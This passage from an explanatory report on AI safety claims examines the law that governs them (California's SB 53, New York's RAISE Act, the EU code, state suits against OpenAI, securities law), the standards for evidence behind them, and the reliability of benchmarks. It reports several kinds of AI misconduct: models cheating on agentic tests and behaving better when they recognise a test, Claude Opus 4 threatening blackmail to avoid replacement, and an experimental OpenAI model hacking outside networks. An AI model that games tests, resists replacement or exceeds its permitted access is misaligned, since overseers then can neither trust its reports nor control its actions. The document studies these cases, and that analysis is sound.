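| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
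| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These test results are much better evidence for a comparative claim than customer testimonials, because an outside organisation ran the tests and the figures include failures that no company would choose to advertise. The results for two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

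The large gaps in the table are hard to explain by chance, but the small ones need more care. Kaur calculates that a tester needs nearly 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is only about 23%. A developer that runs a small test and reports that a new model is "similar" to the last one may have missed a difference.

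An average also may not show where the failures are. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model could reach about 4% by cheating occasionally in all 25, or by cheating every time in one and never in the others. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that uses agents for work like that one scenario. In peralice's own benchmark, most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two tasks, and its average across the benchmark was about 10%, more than twice Gray Swan's figure.

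Differences in test awareness could affect the ranking too. If one model recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests more often than another, and behaves better when it does, it will score better without being any more honest in ordinary use. Gray Swan could check for this by running the same scenarios with and without a line saying that they are a test. If a model's score barely changed, its ranking would be more credible.

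## Laws and lawsuits on statements about AI safety, 2025 to 2026

Gray Swan can embarrass a developer by publishing a poor score, but it cannot punish one for a misleading statement about safety. Advertising law can, but it may not cover system cards and risk reports, where developers make many of their most important safety statements. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which applies to misleading safety statements wherever they appear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

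### California's ban on misleading statements

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

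The law prohibits frontier developers from misleading people in any important way about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would therefore not violate the law.

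California's ban does not apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances." This is stricter than the 1912 law on patent medicines, under which a seller who sincerely believed a worthless tonic worked could escape punishment.

Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the exception might work. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met its threshold, though one had never directly answered the question. If that report counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, Anthropic could reply that it had honestly misread a follow-up conversation. The state would have to argue that the reading was unreasonable and that the error was material. Arguing materiality would be hard because METR agreed that the overall risk was very low.

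Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that amount in about ten minutes. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

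The computing threshold may leave a bigger gap. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations the same way, the ban does not cover what Anthropic says about the risks of those models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

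A ban on misleading statements could also encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release each frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details but must explain why.

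### The first complaint

The law had been in effect for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but said it was taking precautions in case it could.

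OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for the model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work by itself for long periods, an ability it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had.

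The ambiguity might help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53's good-faith exception could excuse a company for honestly misdescribing its compliance, but not for failing to follow its framework, which is a separate violation. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, so a company can benefit from writing its framework vaguely.

California does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint as of early December 2026. The Midas Project itself cannot sue under SB 53.

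### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in 2026 the state amended it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted the difference in reporting deadlines when both laws were still bills.

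The European Union relies more on what companies tell the regulator than on policing what they tell the public. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models must report the model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of release. The report has to justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Many system cards have lacked this. But the public may see only a summary, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

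The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a formal request. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

### What Florida says OpenAI promised

American states have used older consumer-protection laws to challenge the everyday safety claims that SB 53 leaves out. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first such case by a state. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1.

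Florida's 83-page suit opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental-controls page, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the words "Not so" make up the entire first numbered paragraph, which follows the screenshot.

The suit makes ten claims, most about how OpenAI designed, tested and sold ChatGPT. The two that deal most directly with OpenAI's statements allege deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida's test for deception is almost the same as the FTC's. The table lists the main statements Florida objects to, and the last column gives a view of how a court might treat each one.

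| Statement | Florida's evidence against it | Fact or puffery? |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers got dangerous advice; a 16-year-old died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT; the free version did not check ages | Factual, especially "by default" |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Former staff said OpenAI rushed its tests; a safety team promised 20% of the company's computing power got 1% to 2% | Probably puffery by itself, but the 20% promise was specific |
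| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT invented court cases and gave wrong tax advice | Probably puffery, though "Ph.D. level" suggests something testable |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | None about those tasks | Factual |
| Advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business | The same errors, and no warning in the advertisements that ChatGPT can be wrong | An implied factual claim that it is reliable enough for such work |

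The first statement is the most important. "Helps keep teens safe" is not a promise that no teenager will come to harm, so one tragedy does not prove it false, although many parents would probably take it as a strong assurance. "By default" is easier to test because it suggests that the protections work without any action by a parent. Florida alleges that OpenAI did not verify users' ages and that parents got alerts only if they linked their account to their child's, and only in limited situations. OpenAI could answer with records showing what share of its teenage users received the protections automatically.

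The farm and tamale advertisements resemble testimonials because they use one family's success to suggest what ChatGPT can do for others. Florida objects that viewers never learn how often the product makes mistakes, but it does not say that the stories are untrue.

#### How good is the evidence?

Much of Florida's evidence consists of individual cases, including suicides and killings by people who had used ChatGPT. The saved conversations can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how often it gives such answers or what the users would have done without it.

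That second gap matters less to the deception claim than to the others. Florida has to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm to win damages for negligence, but to prove deception it mainly has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. A parent could be misled about the safeguards even if their child never came to harm.

Some of the complaint's statistics are weaker than they look. It cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about news, but that figure covers several companies' products, not ChatGPT alone. It also cites the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues as showing that people "are misdiagnosed by the AI" as often as they would misdiagnose themselves. But the models did far better when researchers gave them the full scenario, and most of the trouble arose in conversations with users.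 The trial still counts against advertising that encourages people to have such conversations with ChatGPT about their health.

The accounts of rushed testing are more specific. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's release to beat Google and allowed one week for safety tests that should have taken months, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida took these accounts from news reports and former employees, but OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute them. If the accounts are accurate, they would undermine any claim that OpenAI tested the model adequately, even if nobody had been hurt.

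Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. This helps show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the danger publicly, but few parents read technical reports, and a warning there would do little to change the impression left by an advertisement.

The suspect in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. This defence addresses the claim that ChatGPT helped to cause the deaths, but not the claim that OpenAI misled people about the product.

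The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

### Nine more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share long passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable."

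They argue that OpenAI also created an appearance of safety through things such as its non-profit origins, its broken promise about computing power, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. An age rating is a good target for a deception case because parents rely on it to make a decision and it is a fairly definite claim about who can use the product. It would be much harder to prove that people took OpenAI's non-profit status as a promise about how ChatGPT would behave.

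The suits cover more than chatbots' advice. In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about this incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A company's disclosure of a failure can therefore be used as evidence against its earlier assurances, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

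OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models adapted for younger users. These are real measures, but listing them doesn't show how well they work. To support the claim that they are "industry-leading", OpenAI would also need to test its rivals' protections.

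Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, also over claims that ChatGPT is safe. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the U.S. Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Readers should know about that connection, as they should know who paid for a testimonial, but it does not make the allegations false.

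Some of the states want courts to impose much stricter rules than the laws they are suing under. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports demands to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). Either order would make OpenAI somewhat like a drug company, which has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on whether any of OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

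### When the audience is investors

A developer that sells shares to the public must also comply with securities law. Under the main anti-fraud rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company can be liable for a false statement, or a half-truth, that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a stricter rule for the registration statement, the document a company files before a public sale of shares. If that document contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, investors who bought shares under it can sue the company without proving intent to deceive.

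Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. It also reports from the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are measurements, so Anthropic could not defend them as puffery if they turned out to be wrong.

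They could also be accurate but misleading. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the amount of software they released. An investor who took the second figure to mean that engineers were 45 times as productive would be badly mistaken. Whether a court would blame the company for that mistake would depend on the rest of the filing.

Opinions can create liability too. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement may mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If a developer wrote, "We believe our model is far below the danger threshold," after relying mainly on a poll of 16 employees, investors could argue that they had expected a more thorough investigation. The developer would face much less legal risk if it described the poll.

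Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose their risks. A company preparing to sell shares normally lists the main risks to its business, because investors may sue if it leaves out a serious one. Its advertisements may barely mention those risks, and a consumer's lawyer could compare the advertisements with the list.

### The White House auditors

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

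The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, and nobody can yet say exactly what the auditors will check. An ordinary audit of internal controls examines a company's own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes. The auditor might pick 20 model releases and check that the safety team approved each one and that someone investigated every failed test.

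Such an audit might have caught the inaccurate summary of Anthropic's staff survey, or the missing set of transcripts that hid a fourth break-in. But an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures perfectly even if its tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Unless the standards require it, auditors may not measure how often a model fails or compare a launch post with the evidence behind it. Companies will also choose their auditors and presumably pay them, so a developer that advertises a clean audit should disclose that connection.

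### Proof before or after the statement

Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer has run no relevant tests, but the statement happens to be true.

In an advertisement, this would break the FTC Act, because the 1972 Pfizer decision requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. Florida courts might reach the same result, since state law tells them to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. But the state's complaint mostly argues that OpenAI's claims were false, which is harder to prove than a lack of evidence for them.

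The statement would not violate SB 53, which bans only statements that are false or misleading. A large developer could still violate the law by releasing a frontier model without publishing the required summary of its risk assessments. But the law sets no quality standard for those assessments and does not require them to support what the company tells the public. New York's law will work similarly. The EU's code comes closest to requiring proof, because a developer that signs it must justify to the regulator its view of the risks, though not each public statement.

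A company is not liable under securities law for making a true claim without evidence, unless the wording implies that it had done tests. But its directors and the banks that sell its shares can usually escape liability under section 11 if they made a reasonable investigation, so they have good reason to ask for the evidence before they sign.

Whether a law requires developers to have evidence for their claims or only punishes false claims matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a developer says the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe is one in 100,000 a year, when it is one in 1,000. The risk is 100 times what the public was told, but there is still about a 99% chance that nothing will happen in the next ten years. An attorney general who had to prove the statement false could not point to any victims, and would probably need the company's own tests. If the law required the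 company to have good evidence before it spoke, the attorney general could ask to see that evidence.

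## Which evidence standards have been proposed for AI claims

A duty to hold good evidence works only if companies can tell what qualifies. American advertising law, under the 1972 Pfizer decision, leaves this to case-by-case judgement. A developer does not have to publish its evidence, only what readers need to avoid being misled, such as the typical result alongside an unusual one.

This approach needs no new legislation and can cover products that did not exist in 1972. The main objection is that companies learn exactly what the standard requires only when the FTC brings a case, and few of its cases so far would guide a leading AI developer. Defenders reply that detailed rules go out of date and can prohibit honest advertising. The rules for American investment advisers are a good test of both arguments.

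### From a ban to disclosure in finance

In 1961 the SEC adopted an advertising rule for investment advisers that, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, prohibited testimonials outright. The ban made some sense, since a client whose shares went up may have been lucky. The SEC did not substantially update the rule for nearly 60 years.

In December 2020 the SEC replaced the ban with conditions, saying that advertising practices and technology had changed (SEC, 2020). The final rule, *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), requires an advertisement with a testimonial to state whether the speaker is a client, whether the adviser paid them, and whether they have a material conflict of interest. These facts must appear with the testimonial, not on a linked page. An adviser generally also needs a written agreement with anyone it pays more than $1,000 a year for praise.

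Some commenters wanted to keep the ban because they expected puffery and a "race to the bottom" as advisers competed for paid praise. Others thought several of the new provisions were unnecessary because general anti-fraud law already covered misleading advertisements. The SEC answered that specific rules would make it clearer to advisers which practices to avoid.

The rule is stricter about results than about praise. An adviser may not present case studies of only its profitable investments if it made similar ones that lost money. It can solve this by disclosing the whole fund's performance over the same period, or by choosing examples by something unrelated to performance, such as alphabetical order. An adviser that advertises returns before fees must also give them after fees. Even a truthful statement that clients made money last year can mislead if a comparable market index did much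 better.

All of this would translate fairly easily to AI. A developer could publish its whole pilot's results beside those of its favourite customer, or quote every tenth customer on an alphabetical list. It could subtract the time people spend checking a tool's work from the time the tool saves, just as funds can report returns after fees. It could also disclose investments, so that people reading GitHub's praise for Claude would learn that Microsoft planned to invest in Anthropic.

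The comparison has a weakness, because companies can measure time saved in many ways, while everyone can calculate a fund's return in much the same way. Disclosure rules also need more supervision than a ban does. In December 2025, SEC examiners warned about advisers' compliance with the marketing rule, particularly on testimonials, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Division of Examinations Shares Further Observations on Marketing Rule Compliance*. InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling* (2026) reports that a month later the agency's staff relaxed a restriction on paying for testimonials from people with certain disciplinary records.

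### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A developer that followed the guide would publish an answer to each question.

The proposed standards depend on whether the claim is about something people can measure directly. A test of arithmetic can support the claim that a model works as a calculator, but it is poor evidence that the model is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult science questions, which companies have used to support broad claims about reasoning. A model can answer multiple-choice science questions without being able to reason well about much else, so the score may be weak evidence for those claims even if it is accurate and the benchmark is well made.

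The guide allows broad claims if the evidence is equally broad. This answers the objection that developers who followed it strictly would publish little except scores, which mean nothing to most buyers. Evidence can also improve. In 2025 Stanford HAI warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on olympiad problems. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is much better evidence of that ability than an olympiad score, so a claim that went too far in 2025 may be reasonable now.

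### A checklist for dangerous abilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For each test, a developer would publish:

- the threat the test is meant to detect, an example question, and the scores that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability;
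- the number of questions and how people or software graded the answers;
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best performance from it;
- the results with a margin of error, and human experts' scores for comparison.

The developer would also say what finding would prove its overall conclusion wrong, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what they meant.

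Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend withholding them from the public but showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. A more basic limit is that STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a bad test.

Still, better reporting can reveal a bad test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three before the checklist existed, and the reports were among the most detailed of their time. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any of the reports. No report included an example question or a concrete description of what would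 disprove its conclusions.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. On a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, but a sentence in the report about the easier format would have warned readers that the tie might be weak evidence that o3 was no better than o1.

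Google's report left out the human experts' scores on some tests. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and described it in so little detail that readers could not tell whether it required planning or just memory. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% also has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

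### Safety claims that others can check

NeurIPS is one of the largest AI research conferences, and scientists and governments take its approval seriously. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has its standards backwards, because researchers who report a routine result usually share enough for others to repeat it, while developers who call a powerful model safe enough to release usually do not. For example, outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic published a good deal about the model and outside organisations tested it.

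Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, with the version of the model, the conditions of the test and the main uncertainties. What else they published would depend on the danger:

- If openness is safe, they would release everything needed to repeat the test.
- If it is not, they would show the material to a confidential panel of five to seven outsiders, who would publish a statement on whether it was adequate.
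- If even a confidential panel cannot see the material, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors could not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold.

Critics might object that companies would stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company can always make a narrower claim, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show the evidence even to a confidential panel. This is a good answer for papers, but developers make most of their safety claims in system cards and launch posts, which no conference reviews. The panel would also begin with at most five papers a year.

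The third option is the most useful part of the plan because anyone could adopt it without a conference. A developer that cannot let outsiders see its evidence can still write "our staff found no sign of this ability in these tests", but it should not write "the model does not have this ability".

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries where failures can kill people later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the case holds.

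A developer could argue that a weaker model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, it would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. The developer chooses the methods, so the format can remain usable as the technology changes rapidly. But the proposal describes safety cases as a tool for companies' own decisions and for regulators, so the public might never see one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with its numbered claims and degrees of confidence, is close to a published safety case.

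The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system's retirement. Engineers call the kind of safety case Greenblatt fears "paper safety", meaning a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

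Feakins and colleagues think too many of the safety cases proposed for AI amount to saying that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. For aircraft engines, tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument, which also covers the careful choices engineers made throughout the design. An AI developer could similarly explain what dangerous material it removed from the training data and why it chose one training method over another.

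Engineers understand an engine far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that nobody designs a model's abilities line by line, and that developers discover many of them after training. Evidence of careful development is therefore useful, but it supports a safety case less strongly for a model than for an engine, and the model's case still depends heavily on tests.

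### Independent audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that people cannot decide whether to trust a developer from published information alone, because some details are legitimately secret and most readers could not interpret them anyway. They want independent experts to see the confidential material, check the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. The public would get a report, possibly redacted, on what the auditors examined, what they concluded and why, and the company's board would get the full version.

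The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they need more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. The proposal recommends this level for leading developers in the near term. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible, so the auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire this month cannot provide either.

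The strongest objection is that auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body to oversee auditors. These protections are sensible, but most do not exist yet. The paper discloses that some of its many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if auditing expanded.

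### Could disclosure duties backfire?

Under all of these proposals, developers would reveal more, but the reaction to Anthropic's 120-page report on Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, suggests a reason to be careful. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had built the scenario to force a choice between blackmail and being replaced, but many headlines left that out, and people on social media attacked the company.

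Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies would respond to the blackmail story by publishing less. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both companies made these decisions before the blackmail story, so the decisions are weak evidence for Goldman's worry, but they show that companies sometimes disclose little even without a backlash to fear.

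There is some evidence of a broader decline. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and leading developers' scores fell by 9 points from the previous year. But competition and trade secrets could explain the drop at least as well as bad publicity.

Goldman concluded that the public needs more disclosure and enough context to understand it. A legal duty to disclose could reduce the backlash, because candour hurts a company most when its rivals stay silent. If every developer had been required to run a blackmail test and publish the result, readers could have compared models, and Anthropic would not have looked uniquely alarming.

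The argument for restraint is stronger against requiring companies to report whatever they happen to find. That requirement gives them a reason not to investigate, much as the 1912 drug law made it risky for a seller to test a tonic. Requiring specific tests avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the tests and replace them when they become too easy.

### Do benchmarks deserve their higher standing?

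Most of these proposals rest on the idea that a systematic test is better evidence than a story. Critics of benchmarks doubt this for three main reasons.

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training. If it saw 30 of 100 questions, and gets all of those right and half of the rest, it will score 65% when its real ability is closer to 50%. According to the same transparency index, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

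Keeping benchmark questions secret helps, but perhaps less reliably than it seems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI systems played developers, investors and a regulator. Private questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because withholding questions could also change which abilities a benchmark rewarded. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a prediction about the real market.

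Developers can also choose which results to report. McCaslin and colleagues note that some have tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by 3 points. The best of the ten will score, on average, about 4.6 points (1.54 × 3) above its true ability. Reporting only that score is like quoting only the most successful customers, and readers cannot detect the selection from the score alone.

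The hardest problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name suggests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that so many benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity that they are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims." *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research showing that tests of AI agents do not support the productivity claims based on them. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. That interaction can matter a lot, since the models in the Oxford-led medical trial did well alone but badly with users.

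Safety scores have the same problem. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time against each of two models. A tester who tries the attack once on each model will report a success rate of 2%, while one who tries it 100 times and counts any success will report 87% (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that even giving every model the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If researchers wrote the attacks to beat one company's safeguards, a rival's model could look safer only because nobody had tried to find its weak points.

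Calling benchmarks "largely useless" goes too far, because a benchmark that measures intelligence poorly can still show that one model fixes more software bugs than another. Systematic tests deserve more trust than testimonials, mainly because outsiders can find faults in the tests. Researchers could explain the tie between o3 and o1 because OpenAI had stated which format it used. Nobody could have found a similar explanation for a quotation saying that o3 felt no better at virology.

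If a developer does not disclose a test's questions, its method and the number of discarded runs, readers have to take the developer's word for the result, as they do with a customer's story.

### One quotation, three disclosures

The FTC's Guides would apply to a hypothetical launch post in which an AI company that sells a contract-drafting tool quotes a law firm as saying, "It cut our drafting time by 60%." The firm measured this carefully, and the claim is true.

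The company had tried the tool with 500 firms, 150 of which (30%) quit. Counting the firms that quit as having saved nothing, the mean saving was 12% and the median was 4%. Those two figures already show that the quoted firm is unusual. About half of the firms, 250, saved at least 4%. If *k* firms saved 60% or more and no firm lost time, then

60*k* + 4(250 − *k*) ≤ 500 × 12,

so *k* is at most 89. No more than about 18% of the firms can have done as well as the one in the advertisement. The company considers three disclosures.

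The disclosure "Individual results may vary" would not be enough. The quotation probably implies that buyers can expect to save around 60%, and buyers can't learn the usual saving from the disclosure, which would be equally true if the median saving were 55%.

The claim "Firms that completed our pilot saved 17% on average" is accurate (12% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 17%), but it would probably fail too, because it leaves out the firms that quit, and a buyer cannot know in advance whether they will be one of them. Including those firms would reduce the average to 12%, but a few very large savings would still pull it up to three times the median.

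**"Half of the 500 firms in our pilot saved 4% or less, and 30% stopped using the tool."** This is the best of the three because it gives the result a typical firm can expect and covers every firm that started. It should appear next to the quotation in easily readable type.

Even with the third disclosure, 4% could be the wrong figure for the company's audience if most of the pilot firms were small law practices and the company advertises to large banks. The company also needs evidence that the tool caused the quoted firm's 60% saving, since the firm might have hired two more lawyers that month. Some readers would still expect too much, as some participants did in the FTC's diet study after learning the average weight loss.

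The company's marketing staff would dislike the third disclosure and might drop the quotation, which would be a reasonable outcome. They could still quote a customer who found the tool pleasant to use, or look for a group that did benefit. If firms that mostly draft leases had a median saving of 45%, the company could advertise that to similar firms. It would need to have planned the comparison in advance or confirmed it in a second pilot, because a company that searches through enough groups will find one with impressive results.

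### How much proof does each claim need?

The six factors from the Pfizer decision give very different answers for different AI products. The table applies them to three invented claims.

| Factor | Writing aid: "Write emails in half the time" | Health assistant: "Know when to see a doctor" | Any model: "No catastrophic risk" |
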